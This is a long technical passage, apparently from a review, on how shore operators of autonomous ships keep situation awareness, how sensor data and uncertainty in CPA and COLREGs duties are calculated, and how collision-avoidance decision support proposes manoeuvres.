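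The best-known trials of a shore centre come from MUNIN, a European project that began in 2012 and designed an uncrewed bulk carrier for ocean voyages. *From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes two days in a prototype centre with four master mariners and one ship's engineer. The participants had 3 to 18 years of experience at sea, and each got about an hour of practice on the system.

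The operator's workstation covered six simulated ships, each with its own dashboard. Every dashboard had nine panels, for areas such as sailing and engines, and each panel showed a green, yellow or red flag. Yellow meant something needed attention, and red meant it needed action. The operator had 54 flags to watch, along with a chart, a weather map and a display of course and speed. A separate indicator showed each ship's mode, such as autonomous or remotely controlled. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who called in a captain or engineer.

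The team ran five scenarios: two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that broke the COLREGs, and a tricky approach to an anchorage where a crew would board. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers filmed and interviewed them.

Much of the trouble started with perception, the first level of situation awareness. One operator, busy with several tasks, missed an alarm. Another participant said of the silent flags, "If there is no audio with the alarm, we probably would miss it." Participants also found it hard to check a problem once they had noticed it. They asked for onboard cameras and sound because they could not feel the waves or hear the engine.

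Projection also suffered, because badly set thresholds delayed some alarms and the alarms did not show how fast the situation was worsening. One participant reported feeling no sense of urgency, which matches the students' worry about being too relaxed ashore. This is a more interesting failure than the missed alarm because adding a buzzer won't fix it. On a ship, the crew can sense urgency from a growing roll or a ferry filling the window before they read a number.

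Man and colleagues also found that the centre's hierarchy hindered shared awareness. The captain, who was to make the final decision, arrived after the problem had begun and relied on the operator's account of it, so the captain was likely to miss anything the operator had missed.

The trials did not include a conventional bridge for comparison, and only one operator attempted each scenario, so they cannot show how much awareness people lose by moving ashore, or separate that loss from the faults of a prototype the participants had barely used. They are useful for showing how awareness breaks down. Some of the causes, such as silent alarms and late thresholds, are easy to fix.

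### The view from the bridge and the view from above

Participants in the MUNIN trials wanted cameras, but a group of Japanese experiments produced mixed results on whether a camera view improves decisions.

In *Effect of perception difference between first- and third-person perspectives*, Kato and Horiguchi (2022) had 32 science and engineering students steer a simulated 100-metre ship through a line of other ships 900 metres apart. Each student steered with a view from the bridge and with a map-like view from above, and with the other ships either stopped or moving. The researchers chose students with no maritime training so that habit would not hide the effect of the view.

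| Other ships | Collisions with the bridge view | Collisions with the view from above |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Moving | 9 of 31 | 7 of 31 |

When the other ships were stopped, the bridge view was much safer, and the students who used it did not travel noticeably further. When the ships were moving, the difference in collisions was small enough to be due to chance, although students who passed behind the nearest ship still left it more room with the bridge view.

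Their opinions help explain this. Of the 24 who expressed a preference, 17 found distances easier to understand from above, but on a similar question, 22 of 24 said the bridge view made them warier of approaching ships. In Endsley's terms, the map may have improved their perception of distance but weakened their comprehension of what it meant.

Kato and Horiguchi suggest that a display could switch automatically from the map to the bridge view at about four ship lengths from an obstacle. That is 400 metres for their ship, which at 12 knots would reach a stationary obstacle in just over a minute. A give-way ship should have acted long before then, so a real centre would need to switch much earlier or show both views throughout.

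Unlike a radar, the map in this experiment showed no CPA or other numbers, because the researchers removed them to isolate the effect of perspective. Earlier experiments did compare radar with a view of the sea. One of them, *Collision Avoidance Judgment at Sea Based on Different Information* (Kato, Fuchi and colleagues, 2017), used 14 trainees with no experience at sea. According to Kato and Horiguchi's summary of this earlier work, novices with radar alone made large turns much earlier than novices with the view alone, while experienced officers made much the same decisions with either. Radar also led people to attend to ships all round, including astern, while the view drew their attention forward.

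An early, large turn away from one hazard can create another. In one scenario, such a turn took the ship away from two approaching vessels but closer to slower ones to starboard that it would otherwise have avoided. An operator who turns to avoid a ferry and then meets fishing boats has the same problem.

Abramowicz-Gerigk and Burciu use prospect theory, an account of how people weigh losses against gains, to predict that operators with limited awareness will be more cautious than officers aboard and keep other ships further away. The larger safety zones might then not fit into busy traffic lanes. They did not test this prediction, and the students with the map view instead passed closer, at least when the avoidance was easy. The students were novices who were not risking a ship or a career, so the prediction may still hold for professionals, but designers should not assume that working remotely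 will make operators more careful.

All these experiments gave people one view at a time. A remote operations centre would normally have radar and at least a forward camera, so it would be more useful to compare radar alone with radar plus that camera. The findings suggest the two would complement each other, with radar showing ships all round and the camera giving a sense of danger ahead. However, this is inferred from separate tests, and an operator who has both may look at only one, as two of Kawashima's three operators did.

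### Keeping the operator in the loop, and getting them back

Porathe, who helped to design MUNIN's shore centre, later proposed two remedies, one of them for a broken connection. When the link drops, the operator loses the camera and radar pictures, and the ship's software has to decide alone. Porathe proposed running an exact copy of that software ashore and feeding it the same information at the same time, so that it should reach the same decisions. During a short break, the copy would go on simulating the encounter, and the operator could watch what the ship was probably doing. The copy might also receive new AIS positions through coastal radio or other ships.

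This mainly serves level three, for both the traffic and the automation. It works only while the copy ashore and the original on board have nearly the same inputs. If a small boat appears just after the break, the ship's sensors may detect it and the ship may turn, while the copy holds its course. Porathe accepts that the simulation would soon be out of date. It might stay accurate for a long time in mid-ocean, but only briefly with a ferry crossing ahead. The display would also have to mark the picture clearly as a prediction, or operators could have a false confidence that a blank screen would not give them.

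The other remedy, which Porathe calls a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display", is for an operator who has been busy with another ship when an alarm sounds. The display opens by itself and shows only what the operator needs for decisions over the next one to ten minutes, along with the software's assessment of the situation and its plan. A timer counts down to when the software will act unless the operator intervenes. Porathe would leave decisions that must be made in less than a minute to the software.

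In a sketch for a small passenger ferry in Trondheim, a vessel approaches from starboard. A solid green line shows the turn the software has chosen, with a certainty index of 98. Dashed green lines show other manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs, and yellow and red lines show ones that do not. The operator can overrule the software by clicking another line. Porathe wants the software always to have a plan and, if necessary, to be carrying it out already, so that operators never have to take over without one, as the pilots of flight 447 did when their autopilot disconnected.

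This display is the most comprehensive of these proposals because it supports each level of situation awareness and shows the automation's intentions as well as the traffic. It also depends the most on the software being right. Porathe points out that the display will not open if the software has not detected the problem, and will waste the operator's time with irrelevant information if the diagnosis is wrong. A subtler risk is that a display showing only what matters to the crossing with the ferry might leave out the fishing boats, and the operator would have no reason to ask about them.

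Porathe's paper includes no trial of either idea because the pandemic limited the study to desk research without users. The MUNIN trials support the view that operators struggle to catch up after an alarm, but they don't show that either idea would help.

### Bringing the bridge ashore

Another group at the same university, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), has tried to restore some of the sensations operators lose when they work away from the ship. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes an earlier simulator there that showed one camera view from a ferry, overlaid with speed, heading and passenger numbers. Gusev and colleagues went further in 2025 with a workstation called Prometheus. According to *Situation awareness by design*, an account from the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster, the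 workstation went through seven rounds of design, from a single screen in a van to a cockpit with a 225-degree panorama, directional sound and controls that give physical feedback.

The workstation mainly helps with level-one situation awareness, and its sound and feedback address what MUNIN's participants missed. But if the 225-degree panorama is centred on the bow, it leaves out the 135 degrees astern, and a ship approaching from that sector counts as overtaking under the COLREGs.

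The team tested Prometheus with a real vessel, the small research ferry *milliAmpere1*. Ocean Autonomy Cluster reports that the system substantially improved awareness and reduced mental load, but it gives no measurements or number of participants, and most of the people it quotes built the system. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a further trial on the same ferry, in a sheltered harbour basin in Trondheim. Five experts used a version of Prometheus with an added display, imagining that they were responsible for ten ferries and that one had developed a problem. They took control of the real ferry over a 5G connection and talked through what they were doing, and the researchers sorted their comments under awareness, clarity of the interface, workload and trust. A trial like this is good for finding faults in a design, but testing whether the panorama improves awareness would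 require running SAGAT with and without it.

Virtual and augmented reality extend the same approach. In virtual reality, the operator wears a headset or stands inside a three-dimensional display and looks around the ship, which again helps with level one. Augmented reality lays information over the camera picture, such as a label giving the ferry's CPA. This could help with level two by showing an object's significance next to the object. Zhang and colleagues describe both as increasingly common in remote operations centres, and mention small drones that could fly ahead to extend the view. They present these as ways to enrich awareness, which describes the technology's purpose rather than a measured effect.

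### Whether more views would overload the operator

Nearly all of these remedies give the operator more to look at. The students at Chalmers recognised that a centre displaying everything an officer perceives aboard would overload the operator with data. One of them predicted that people ashore would receive much more information and be less able to tell what mattered. The operator who missed an alarm in the MUNIN trials was at a workstation full of information.

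However, in Murai's (2026) *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS*, an experienced captain watched replayed data, video and sound from four vessels at once, while sensors tracked the captain's eyes and heartbeat. The captain's gaze shifted with the congestion of the waters, and mental workload stayed stable over six scenarios. But the captain only had to watch and could not steer, and no ship was at risk. Murai also concluded that the work requires experience of the ship and the sea area, so a newcomer might have fared worse.

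The objection applies most strongly to adding separate screens. Kawashima's operators hardly looked at a control panel that repeated figures from another display, and they had to gather the rest of their information from three screens, one of them awkwardly far away. The mariners with the integrated bridge did better in poor visibility because of how the system combined information, not because it added another instrument. A panorama may reduce the effort if it replaces several small camera windows, and a directional sound can draw attention to a ship without taking up screen space.

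Delay makes the problem harder. According to Murai, one skill that operators of several ships will need is combining readings that arrive with different delays. If the camera picture of a ferry is a few seconds older than its radar position, the two will not line up, and the operator has to decide whether they show one ship or two.

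## Combining sensor information and calculating what stays uncertain

Before the operator sees a camera picture and a radar echo, software has normally used sensor fusion to determine whether they show the same ship. A good system also calculates how large the error in each object's estimated position and motion may be. Other uncertainties, such as whether a ferry's captain is about to turn, involve things that no sensor measures.

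### What each sensor measures and misses

Combining sensor information helps because different sensors fail for different reasons. The table is based mainly on a comparison in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026).

| Sensor | What it provides | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Identity, course, speed and position to about 10 metres, at long range and in any weather | Ships with no AIS or with it switched off; false reports; updates are less frequent than radar's |
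| S-band radar (longer waves) | Distance and bearing at long range, even in rain and fog | Small boats and fine detail |
| X-band radar (shorter waves) | The same in finer detail, including small boats and buoys | Objects behind heavy rain or among echoes from waves |
| Ordinary camera | Direction, shape, colour and type of vessel | Distance and speed; anything that darkness, fog, rain or glare hides |
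| Thermal camera | Heat, so it works at night | Fine detail; objects against a warm background or in heavy rain |
| Lidar | Three-dimensional shape to about 2 centimetres, from timed laser pulses | Anything far away; rain, haze and reflections from the water disturb it |

Even a radar that is working properly measures position with some error. IMO's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers sets installed since July 2008, allows an error of 1° in bearing and, in distance, 30 metres or 1 percent of the range scale in use, whichever is greater. For a ferry 5 nautical miles away, on a radar set to its 6-mile scale, the allowed error is about 160 metres sideways and 110 metres in distance. The display must also separate two objects at the same distance if their bearings differ by 2.5°. Two fishing boats one nautical mile away may therefore appear as one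 echo if they are less than about 80 metres apart.

### Turning readings into a track

A track is the software's running estimate of one object's position, course and speed. To build one, the software first converts every reading to the same map and time. Radar gives distance and bearing from the antenna, AIS gives latitude and longitude, and a camera gives only a position in an image. Converting a camera reading requires a precise measure of where the camera points, and Liu and colleagues warn that pitching and long-term vibration can introduce errors in it.

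The software then matches readings to objects. It predicts where each tracked object should be by now and looks for readings close to that position. The acceptable gap depends on the expected error, so 150 metres is normal for an object 5 miles away but suggests a wrong match for one 300 metres away. When the ferry passes near a fishing boat, one echo may fit both tracks. Many systems then give each possible match a probability instead of choosing immediately. A wrong match can swap the two tracks, so the system assigns the ferry's course and speed to the fishing boat.

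Finally, the software updates the track, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter weights its own prediction and the new reading according to how accurate each is. Suppose it predicts the ferry's east–west position with a typical error of 100 metres, and the new radar reading has a typical error of 50 metres. The weight on the reading is

K = 100² ÷ (100² + 50²) = 0.8

If the reading lies 60 metres west of the prediction, the filter moves its estimate 48 metres west. The typical error falls to 100 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 45 metres, which is smaller than the error of either source alone. The error then grows until the next reading, because the ferry may have sped up or turned. A real filter does this for position, course and speed together.

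The error estimate can be wrong too. A filter designed for steady motion will lag when the ferry turns, and its error estimate will be too small until it catches up. Filters also usually treat the errors in successive readings as independent. If the ship's compass is 2° out, every radar bearing is wrong in the same direction, so combining a hundred of them shrinks the error estimate without removing the compass error.

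### When the sources disagree

If the ferry's AIS position is half a mile from its radar echo, averaging the two would place the ferry where there is no ship. Under the IMO radar standard, the display instead shows one symbol when the two sources roughly agree, using the AIS data by default. When they differ enough, it shows two separate targets, and the standard specifies that "No alarm should be raised."

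When a ferry's radar track drifts away from the position the ferry reports, the display can start showing two ships instead of one, with no audible alert. This is tolerable on a bridge, where the officer can look out and count ships. It is a bigger problem for an operator ashore, who may have been relying on the reported position during the drift. The display should at least mark that the two symbols were recently one.

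The pattern of disagreement can suggest the cause. If only the ferry's AIS position disagrees with its radar echo, the fault is probably in the ferry's equipment, or someone is transmitting a false position. If every AIS symbol has shifted the same way from its echo, the operator should suspect their own ship's compass or satellite positioning. Liu and colleagues mention, for example, a converted cruise boat in South Korea's Pohang Canal whose satellite fix got worse under steel bridges. An AIS symbol with no echo may be a false signal or a boat too small for the radar to detect, and the operator has to treat it as real until there is evidence otherwise.

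Some newer fusion methods estimate each sensor's current reliability and give less weight to any that have degraded. This works well when sensors fail separately, but heavy rain degrades the cameras and the X-band radar together, and no weighting can reveal a boat that none of the sensors detected.

The radar standard also calls for a clear indication when input data are of poor quality, and an alert when the picture freezes or the radar loses a tracked target. Fusion software that sends only one symbol per ship to shore can easily drop these warnings, although the operator there needs them more than an officer on the bridge does.

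### What else the decision needs

Whether the cargo ship can turn safely depends not only on the surrounding traffic but also on the charted depth and on wind, current and waves, which affect both how the ship handles and how well its sensors work. It also depends on the state of the machinery, because a ship with a steering fault or reduced power may not be able to make the turn that the planner has calculated.

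The operator also needs to know how good the connection is, because it determines how old the picture is. The ferry and the cargo ship approach each other at 15.6 knots, so a picture ten seconds old shows the ferry about 80 metres from its true position relative to the ship. Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, in *A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, describe the link as a mixture of satellite, radio and mobile networks, and list uncertainty in remote awareness of the surroundings as an unsolved problem. Some objects, such as a diver's flag, also matter for what they mean, but a detector may record the flag only as a small object.

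### Which doubts more data can remove

Uncertainty can have causes other than a shortage of data. In the crossing with the ferry, at least four things are uncertain, and more sensor readings would fully help with only one of them.

| What is uncertain | Example | Do more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Position and motion | Is the ferry's course 270° or 265°? | Yes, up to the limits of the sensors |
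| Intention | Will the ferry hold its course or turn for its berth? | Partly, because behaviour gives clues, but only the crew know the plan |
| Which rule applies | Is a ship almost dead ahead meeting head-on or crossing? | Partly, because better bearings help near a boundary, but some of the wording needs judgement |
| Competence of the system | Can this software detect small boats in this rain? | Only data from tests in similar conditions |

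Competence is the easiest of these to overlook, because a detector can be wrong without indicating any uncertainty. The software may display a score of 95 percent next to the ferry and nothing next to the wooden boat it never found. Liu and colleagues report that most public collections of maritime images come from clear weather and ordinary colour cameras, and that few tests record how bad the visibility was. Researchers partly fill this gap with artificial images. For example, they simulate haze by blending each pixel of a clear picture with a uniform grey, using more grey where less light would get through. Training on such pictures may improve a detector, but only trials in real fog can show how many boats it misses there.

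Radar makers already have to provide similar information. Under the IMO standard, the radar's manual should state how much detection worsens in light and heavy rain and in two sea states. A remote operations centre could compare figures like these with the current weather and warn the operator when the automation is leaving its operational design domain.

### How close the ferry will pass

Only position and motion can be calculated. Suppose the cargo ship is steering north at 12 knots, and the ferry is 3 nautical miles east and 4 nautical miles north of it, steering west at 10 knots. A knot is one nautical mile (1,852 metres) per hour.

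Write each quantity as an east part and a north part. The ferry's position relative to the cargo ship is Δp = (3, 4). Its relative velocity, the ferry's velocity minus the cargo ship's, is Δv = (−10, 0) − (0, 12) = (−10, −12). The standard formulas are then

TCPA = −(Δp · Δv) ÷ (Δv · Δv)

CPA = length of (Δp + Δv × TCPA)

The dot means multiplying the two east parts, multiplying the two north parts, and adding the results. So TCPA is 78 ÷ 244 = 0.32 hours, or 19.2 minutes. At that moment the ferry is 0.20 miles west and 0.16 miles north of the cargo ship, which makes the CPA 0.26 miles, or about 470 metres. The ferry will have crossed ahead of the cargo ship just before then. The ferry approaches from starboard, so the cargo ship has to give way.

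Now suppose the estimate of the ferry's course is wrong by 5°.

| The ferry's true course | CPA | TCPA |
|---|---|---|
| 5° south of west | 0.08 miles (140 metres) | 18.4 minutes |
| West, as estimated | 0.26 miles (470 metres) | 19.2 minutes |
| 5° north of west | 0.43 miles (800 metres) | 20.0 minutes |

The operator therefore knows quite well when the ships will be closest but has a poor idea of how close they will be. At about 7° south of west, they would collide.

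Juszkiewicz (2016) reproduces the IMO standard's accuracy limits for a radar that has tracked a ship steadily for three minutes. In 95 percent of cases, the course should be right to within 5°, the speed to within about half a knot and the CPA to within 0.3 miles. The permitted error in CPA is larger than the ferry's CPA. Accuracy may be much worse just after the radar picks up a ship or while either ship is turning.

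The standard also requires the radar to give an alarm when CPA and TCPA fall below limits that the user sets. If the CPA limit is 0.25 miles, a calculated CPA of 0.26 miles would not set off the alarm, although the true distance might be 0.08 miles. Tracking the ferry for longer would narrow the range of possible distances, provided that it holds its course. But an operator needs to know about an error mainly when it could change the decision. If the master wants at least half a mile, for example, all the distances in the table are too small, so the cargo ship has to act whichever is right, and waiting for a better estimate only uses up time.

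### The probability of having to give way

*Stochastic COLREGs Evaluation for Safe Navigation under Uncertainty* (Hansen, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single CPA with the probability that a risk of collision exists. The method uses the tracking filter's error estimates to draw thousands of slightly different positions, courses and speeds for the two ships, and calculates the CPA for each draw. The probability is the share of draws in which the CPA is below a chosen limit.

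They use random draws because no simple formula describes the result. A CPA cannot be less than zero, so a symmetrical error in course can produce a lopsided spread of distances. None of the standard curves they tried fitted that spread properly.

The method also works out which rule applies. It classifies each ship's position, as seen from the other, as roughly ahead (within 5° of the bow), to starboard, to port or in the wide sector astern. It needs both views because a vessel dead ahead could be meeting the ship head-on or about to be overtaken by it. Each pair of sectors corresponds to a rule and a duty to give way or stand on. The probability of having to give way is the probability of a risk multiplied by the probability that, given a risk, the duty is to give way.

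Hansen and colleagues calculated this in two ways: by fitting a smooth curve to the draws, and by running each draw through a fixed series of yes-or-no tests and counting the outcomes. The results were nearly the same, but the tests have an advantage for operators because they end in a label, such as "port crossing", that a person can check. Both methods work for any pair of ships, so software could also anticipate that the ferry will have to turn for a third ship.

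The probability of a risk depends heavily on the chosen limit. In their simulations, the limit was five times the ship's length. For a 100-metre cargo ship, that would be 500 metres, just above the ferry's calculated CPA. If the errors in the ferry's course and speed only just meet the radar standard, the probability is about 55 percent with this limit and about 99 percent with a limit of half a mile.

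They tested the method on three simulated encounters close to a boundary, with a 30-metre ship and a passing-distance limit of 150 metres. If errors were ignored, the ship would appear to have no duty to give way in any of them. In the starboard crossing, the other ship would pass at 177 metres, just outside the limit. The other two were half a degree on the stand-on side of a line between two rules. The table gives the probability of having to give way at six levels of tracking error.

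| Relative tracking error | Starboard crossing | Head-on or port crossing | Overtaking or crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 34% | 39% |
| 1 | 39% | 51% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 57% | 45% |
| 2 | 28% | 57% | 43% |
| 5 | 13% | 40% | 30% |

With small errors, the method works as intended and reveals a duty that the plain calculation misses. With very large errors, the probability falls again because the draws are spread so widely that few bring the ships close together. A ship that gave way only above a fixed probability could therefore become less likely to give way as its data got worse. Rule 7 of the COLREGs, on risk of collision, requires the opposite: "If there is any doubt such risk shall be deemed to exist."

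This problem is mostly theoretical for a ship under steady radar tracking. In the starboard crossing, the probability peaks when the typical error in the other ship's speed is around 3 knots, far more than the radar standard allows. It could matter when the sensors have only just detected a small boat, which is also when an operator most needs a warning. One remedy would be to treat a poor track as a reason for caution, whatever the calculated probability.

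Hansen and colleagues discuss how much probability should count as "doubt" but leave the choice to the system's builder. A threshold of 5 percent, borrowed from statistical testing, would make the ship give way in 17 of the 18 cases in the table, and they suspect that most navigators would do the same. They also argue for a threshold below 25 percent, since the probability is 25 percent when a collision risk is as likely as not and the two possible duties are equally likely. However, a ship with a low threshold will sometimes turn when the other crew expect it to stand on.

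The simulations assumed perfect knowledge of the ship's own position and motion and of the other vessel's type. No navigators took part. The results therefore show that the calculation can work, but not that it helps people make better decisions.

### Inferring what the other crew intend

All these calculations project both ships forward in straight lines, but the ferry's crew may be about to turn. The COLREGs help by requiring manoeuvres large enough for another crew to notice, but a manoeuvre shows what the crew intend only once it has begun.

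*Intention modeling and inference for autonomous collision avoidance at sea* (2022) argues that an autonomous ship has to infer other crews' intentions because the COLREGs are loosely worded and seafarers also follow unwritten rules. The COLREGs require action in "ample time" and passing at a "safe distance" without giving numbers, so two competent crews can expect different things. The paper's model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked variables whose probabilities change as evidence arrives. It uses observable variables, such as changes of course, to infer hidden ones, such as what passing distance the other crew consider safe, which rule they think applies, and whether they mean to follow it. If a give-way ship holds its course long after most ships would have turned, the probability that its crew intend to give way falls.

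In *Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control*, Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues (2023) ran the model on recorded AIS tracks of real encounters. The model inferred the ships' intentions correctly and could distinguish a ship that failed to give way from one that gave way in the wrong direction. It was weaker at detecting when an encounter had begun. This weakness is significant because a ship's steady course is no evidence of its crew's intentions before they see any need to act.

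Mahipala, Tengesdal and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of an Intention-Aware Probabilistic Framework for Trajectory Prediction*, also accounted for shallow water and planned waypoints. A crew with rocks to starboard may not turn to starboard even when the rules call for it, and a crew whose planned route will soon take them away from the other ship may see no need for an evasive turn. The network starts with probabilities drawn largely from past traffic, including a 98 percent chance that a crew intend to follow the COLREGs when avoiding another ship. It then scores several possible future tracks by how well each fits the inferred intentions.

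They tested the model on three recorded encounters. In a head-on meeting, one ship turned to port towards its next waypoint instead of to starboard. The probability that it was avoiding the other ship dropped to zero three minutes into the record, as it turned. In a fjord crossing, the same probability reached zero after seven minutes, during a turn that had begun at five. Until then, the model had treated both explanations as possible. It could usefully identify the reason for a turn soon after the turn began, but it did not predict the turn. It was better at ruling out possibilities, and in confined waters it gave no weight to tracks that led aground.

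Those results probably overstate how well the model would perform in live use. Mahipala and colleagues assumed that the software knew each ship's next waypoint, which they chose from the recorded tracks. A live system would have to guess the waypoints from earlier voyages or receive the route from the other ship. For an operator, the most valuable part may be a variable for behaviour that the model does not cover. A rise in the probability of such behaviour is a reason for the software to report that its predictions no longer apply.

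Other researchers use the inference to decide what the ship should do. Cho, Kim and Kim infer whether the other ship will comply with the COLREGs, so that the autonomous ship can prepare if it won't. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) describes a planner that sometimes chooses the ship's movements to find out which side another vessel intends to pass on. This fits poorly with the COLREGs, which discourage a succession of small course changes because other crews find them hard to interpret.

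The newest of these studies, *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic* (Mahipala, Tran and colleagues, 2026), deals with crewed ships that lack the equipment to negotiate digitally with uncrewed ones. The uncrewed ship uses a network of this kind to predict how the crew will respond, and plans as if the crew had negotiated. This method, too, was tested in simulation.

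### Exchanging planned routes

The ferry could transmit its route, which is a simpler way to learn where it is going. Suppose it plans to turn north in ten minutes. If both ships follow their planned routes, they would come no closer than 1.3 miles, compared with 0.26 miles if both hold their course. Even a perfectly accurate radar could not show the turn before it happens.

Engineers have built and tested systems that share ships' intended routes. In *Supporting Situation Awareness on the bridge*, a 2015 simulator study, experienced officers approached a port with other ships' intended routes available on the electronic chart. A later European project, Sea Traffic Management, produced a version in which each ship broadcasts its next seven waypoints over AIS. Other crews can display these waypoints, a predicted meeting point and the closest point of approach along the planned routes.

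In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested this version with 24 experienced navigators in bridge simulators in Sweden and Britain. The navigators sailed six traffic scenarios with and without the route display, in calm weather and good visibility. They generally trusted the routes, and most used them in their decisions. They breached the COLREGs more often with the display than without it.

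The ferry example suggests how this could happen. A navigator who sees the ferry's planned turn may see no need to give way and hold course for ten minutes. If the ferry's crew then stay on their course, about nine minutes remain. Aylward and colleagues point out that the prediction becomes wrong whenever a ship leaves its route and nobody updates the broadcast by hand. The prediction was designed for long-range planning, not for avoiding a ship close by. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, feared before the test that crews would start avoiding collisions from the chart display alone, and the result gives that fear some support.

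Other obstacles are practical. Small boats without AIS will not send routes, so a display of planned routes may look more complete than it is. Equipment from different makers has to use one format, which an earlier European project supplied. People in the shipping industry also tend to share information only with those who need it. Zhang and colleagues recommend sending standardised messages about routes and intentions over VDES, a newer maritime radio system for exchanging data. Standard messages would help software on different ships interpret each other's data, but they would not oblige crews to follow the plans they had announced.

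Route exchange would give operators more information about other ships' intentions than further inference from AIS tracks, particularly for autonomous ships, whose software could update the broadcast route whenever it changed the plan. Receiving software should keep comparing the announced route with the radar track and discard the prediction based on that route as soon as the two diverge. It should also show the closest point of approach (CPA) for straight-line courses next to the CPA for the planned routes, so that the operator can see how much the passing distance depends on the other ship turning as announced.

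### Probabilities, ranges or warnings on the screen

None of these studies tested whether navigators make the best decisions when the same encounter is presented as a probability, a range or a plain warning. Some of the closest evidence comes from *Autonomy aweigh* (Zoubir, 2025), which studied route-planning software with 48 experienced seafarers in a simulator and 20 online. Participants preferred software to gather and analyse the information and people to make the decision. That supports giving operators the results of an analysis instead of only a verdict, though the study concerned energy-efficient routes, not collisions. In the route-exchange trial, navigators relied on a predicted meeting point that would be correct only if the other crew followed its plan.

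A single percentage looks like the worst choice for the main display. In the simulated starboard crossing, the probability was 37 percent with fairly small errors and 13 percent with very large ones, so an operator who saw only 13 percent would be reassured by bad data. A percentage also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. "60 percent safe" might mean that the radar track is poor or that the ferry may turn, and the operator would respond differently to each. Probabilities are more useful inside the software, for example to decide which of several ships needs the operator's attention first.

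For position and motion, a range is probably better. "CPA 0.08 to 0.43 miles" uses a unit navigators already know, and they can compare it directly with the distance they want to keep. A chart could show the range as a widening band ahead of the ferry. The alarm should then depend on the near end of the range, because a calculated CPA of 0.26 miles would not trigger an alarm set at 0.25 miles.

When a ferry's intention is unclear, it may turn or hold its course, and averaging the two gives a track that matches neither. Showing two or three possible tracks on the chart, with the most dangerous one marked, would tell the operator what to watch for. When the system's competence is in doubt, it should give a plain warning with the reason, such as "small boats may not be detected in this rain". Operators would take a number to mean that the miss rate had been measured in those conditions, but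 for most systems it has not been.

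## Decision support: from warnings to proposed manoeuvres

An operator who sees "CPA 0.08 to 0.43 miles" next to the ferry knows the cargo ship must act, but still has to work out how. Decision support systems differ mainly in how much of that work they do. The simplest systems sound an alarm, while the most automated choose a turn and carry it out unless someone objects.

### Six kinds of support

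| Function | In the encounter with the ferry | What the operator gains | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Sounds when the CPA falls below a limit | Notices the ferry while busy elsewhere | Sounds so often that people ignore it, or stays silent just outside the limit |
| Risk ranking | Puts the ferry above the fishing boats | Knows where to look first | Treats ships one at a time, although avoiding the first may mean approaching the second |
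| Display of safe and unsafe courses | Shades the courses that pass too close to the ferry | Can check any manoeuvre, including their own idea | Leaves unshaded a course that breaks the COLREGs or leads to an undetected boat |
| Set of options | Offers a turn to starboard or a lower speed | Can compare outcomes without calculating them | Omits the best manoeuvre, or takes too long to compare |
| One recommendation | Proposes 30° to starboard | Has an answer when time is short | The operator approves it unchecked, or stops using the system after one bad proposal |
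| Action unless vetoed | Turns in two minutes unless stopped | The ship gives way even if nobody responds | A wrong turn goes ahead because the operator was busy |

The main drawback of recommending manoeuvres is that an operator can approve a recommendation without looking at the traffic, whereas acting on an alarm requires looking. However, *Foundation models on the bridge* cites an experiment in which operators with little time to take over did even worse without decision support.

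The table is ordered by how much of the decision the software takes over, which doesn't show how much it influences people. *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (Aylward, 2022) brings together studies with 65 bridge officers and 16 operators of vessel traffic services, who assist ships from shore. The thesis classifies each system by which stages of a decision it automates. The route-exchange display automated no part of choosing a manoeuvre, yet navigators breached the COLREGs more often when they had it. Designers therefore can't assume that a system is harmless because it only displays information.

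Many systems combine several functions. *Holistic collision avoidance decision support system for watchkeeping deck officers* describes one that detects a conflict, helps select a manoeuvre and supports its execution, with alerts at each stage. Its designers surveyed navigators about how much space they want around their ship, and the system uses the answers to estimate when an officer would like to act. This should reduce unwelcome alarms if officers act at the distances they gave in the survey.

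### How a planner produces a proposal

The last three functions need software that can generate manoeuvres. One common method is simulation-based model predictive control. The software predicts the results of several possible actions, begins the best one, and soon predicts again with fresh data. The version by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, works like this:

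1. The planner lists candidate manoeuvres. It combines 13 course changes, from 90° to port to 90° to starboard in steps of 15°, with four engine commands: keep speed, slow ahead, stop and full reverse. This gives 52 candidates, including carrying on as planned.
2. It simulates each candidate with a model of the ship, including the effects of wind and current. It normally assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed.
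3. It gives each simulated outcome a cost.
4. It sends the cheapest candidate to the autopilot or, in a decision support system, to the operator.
5. It repeats the process about every five seconds.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, used a version whose total cost is the sum of seven terms.

| Term | What raises the cost |
|---|---|
| Collision risk | Passing close to a moving vessel |
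| COLREGs | Breaking a rule |
| Transition | Switching partway through to a different way of passing the other ship |
| Planned speed | Departing from it |
| Planned course | Departing from it |
| Previous speed choice | Changing it |
| Previous course choice | Changing it |

The last two terms make the planner less likely to propose a new manoeuvre every five seconds. Without them, the operator might still be judging one turn when the planner replaced it with another, and the ferry's crew would see the ship repeatedly change course. The original design also penalises running aground.

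Johansen and colleagues calculate the collision cost at each moment of the simulation. With their typical settings, it is

cost = K × v² × (1 ÷ t) × (safe distance ÷ d)⁴

where d is the predicted distance to the other ship, t is the time until that moment, v is the ships' relative speed, and K is a weight that can depend on the type of vessel. The cost is zero if d is greater than the safe distance. Inside the safe distance, halving d makes the cost 16 times as high, while halving t only doubles it.

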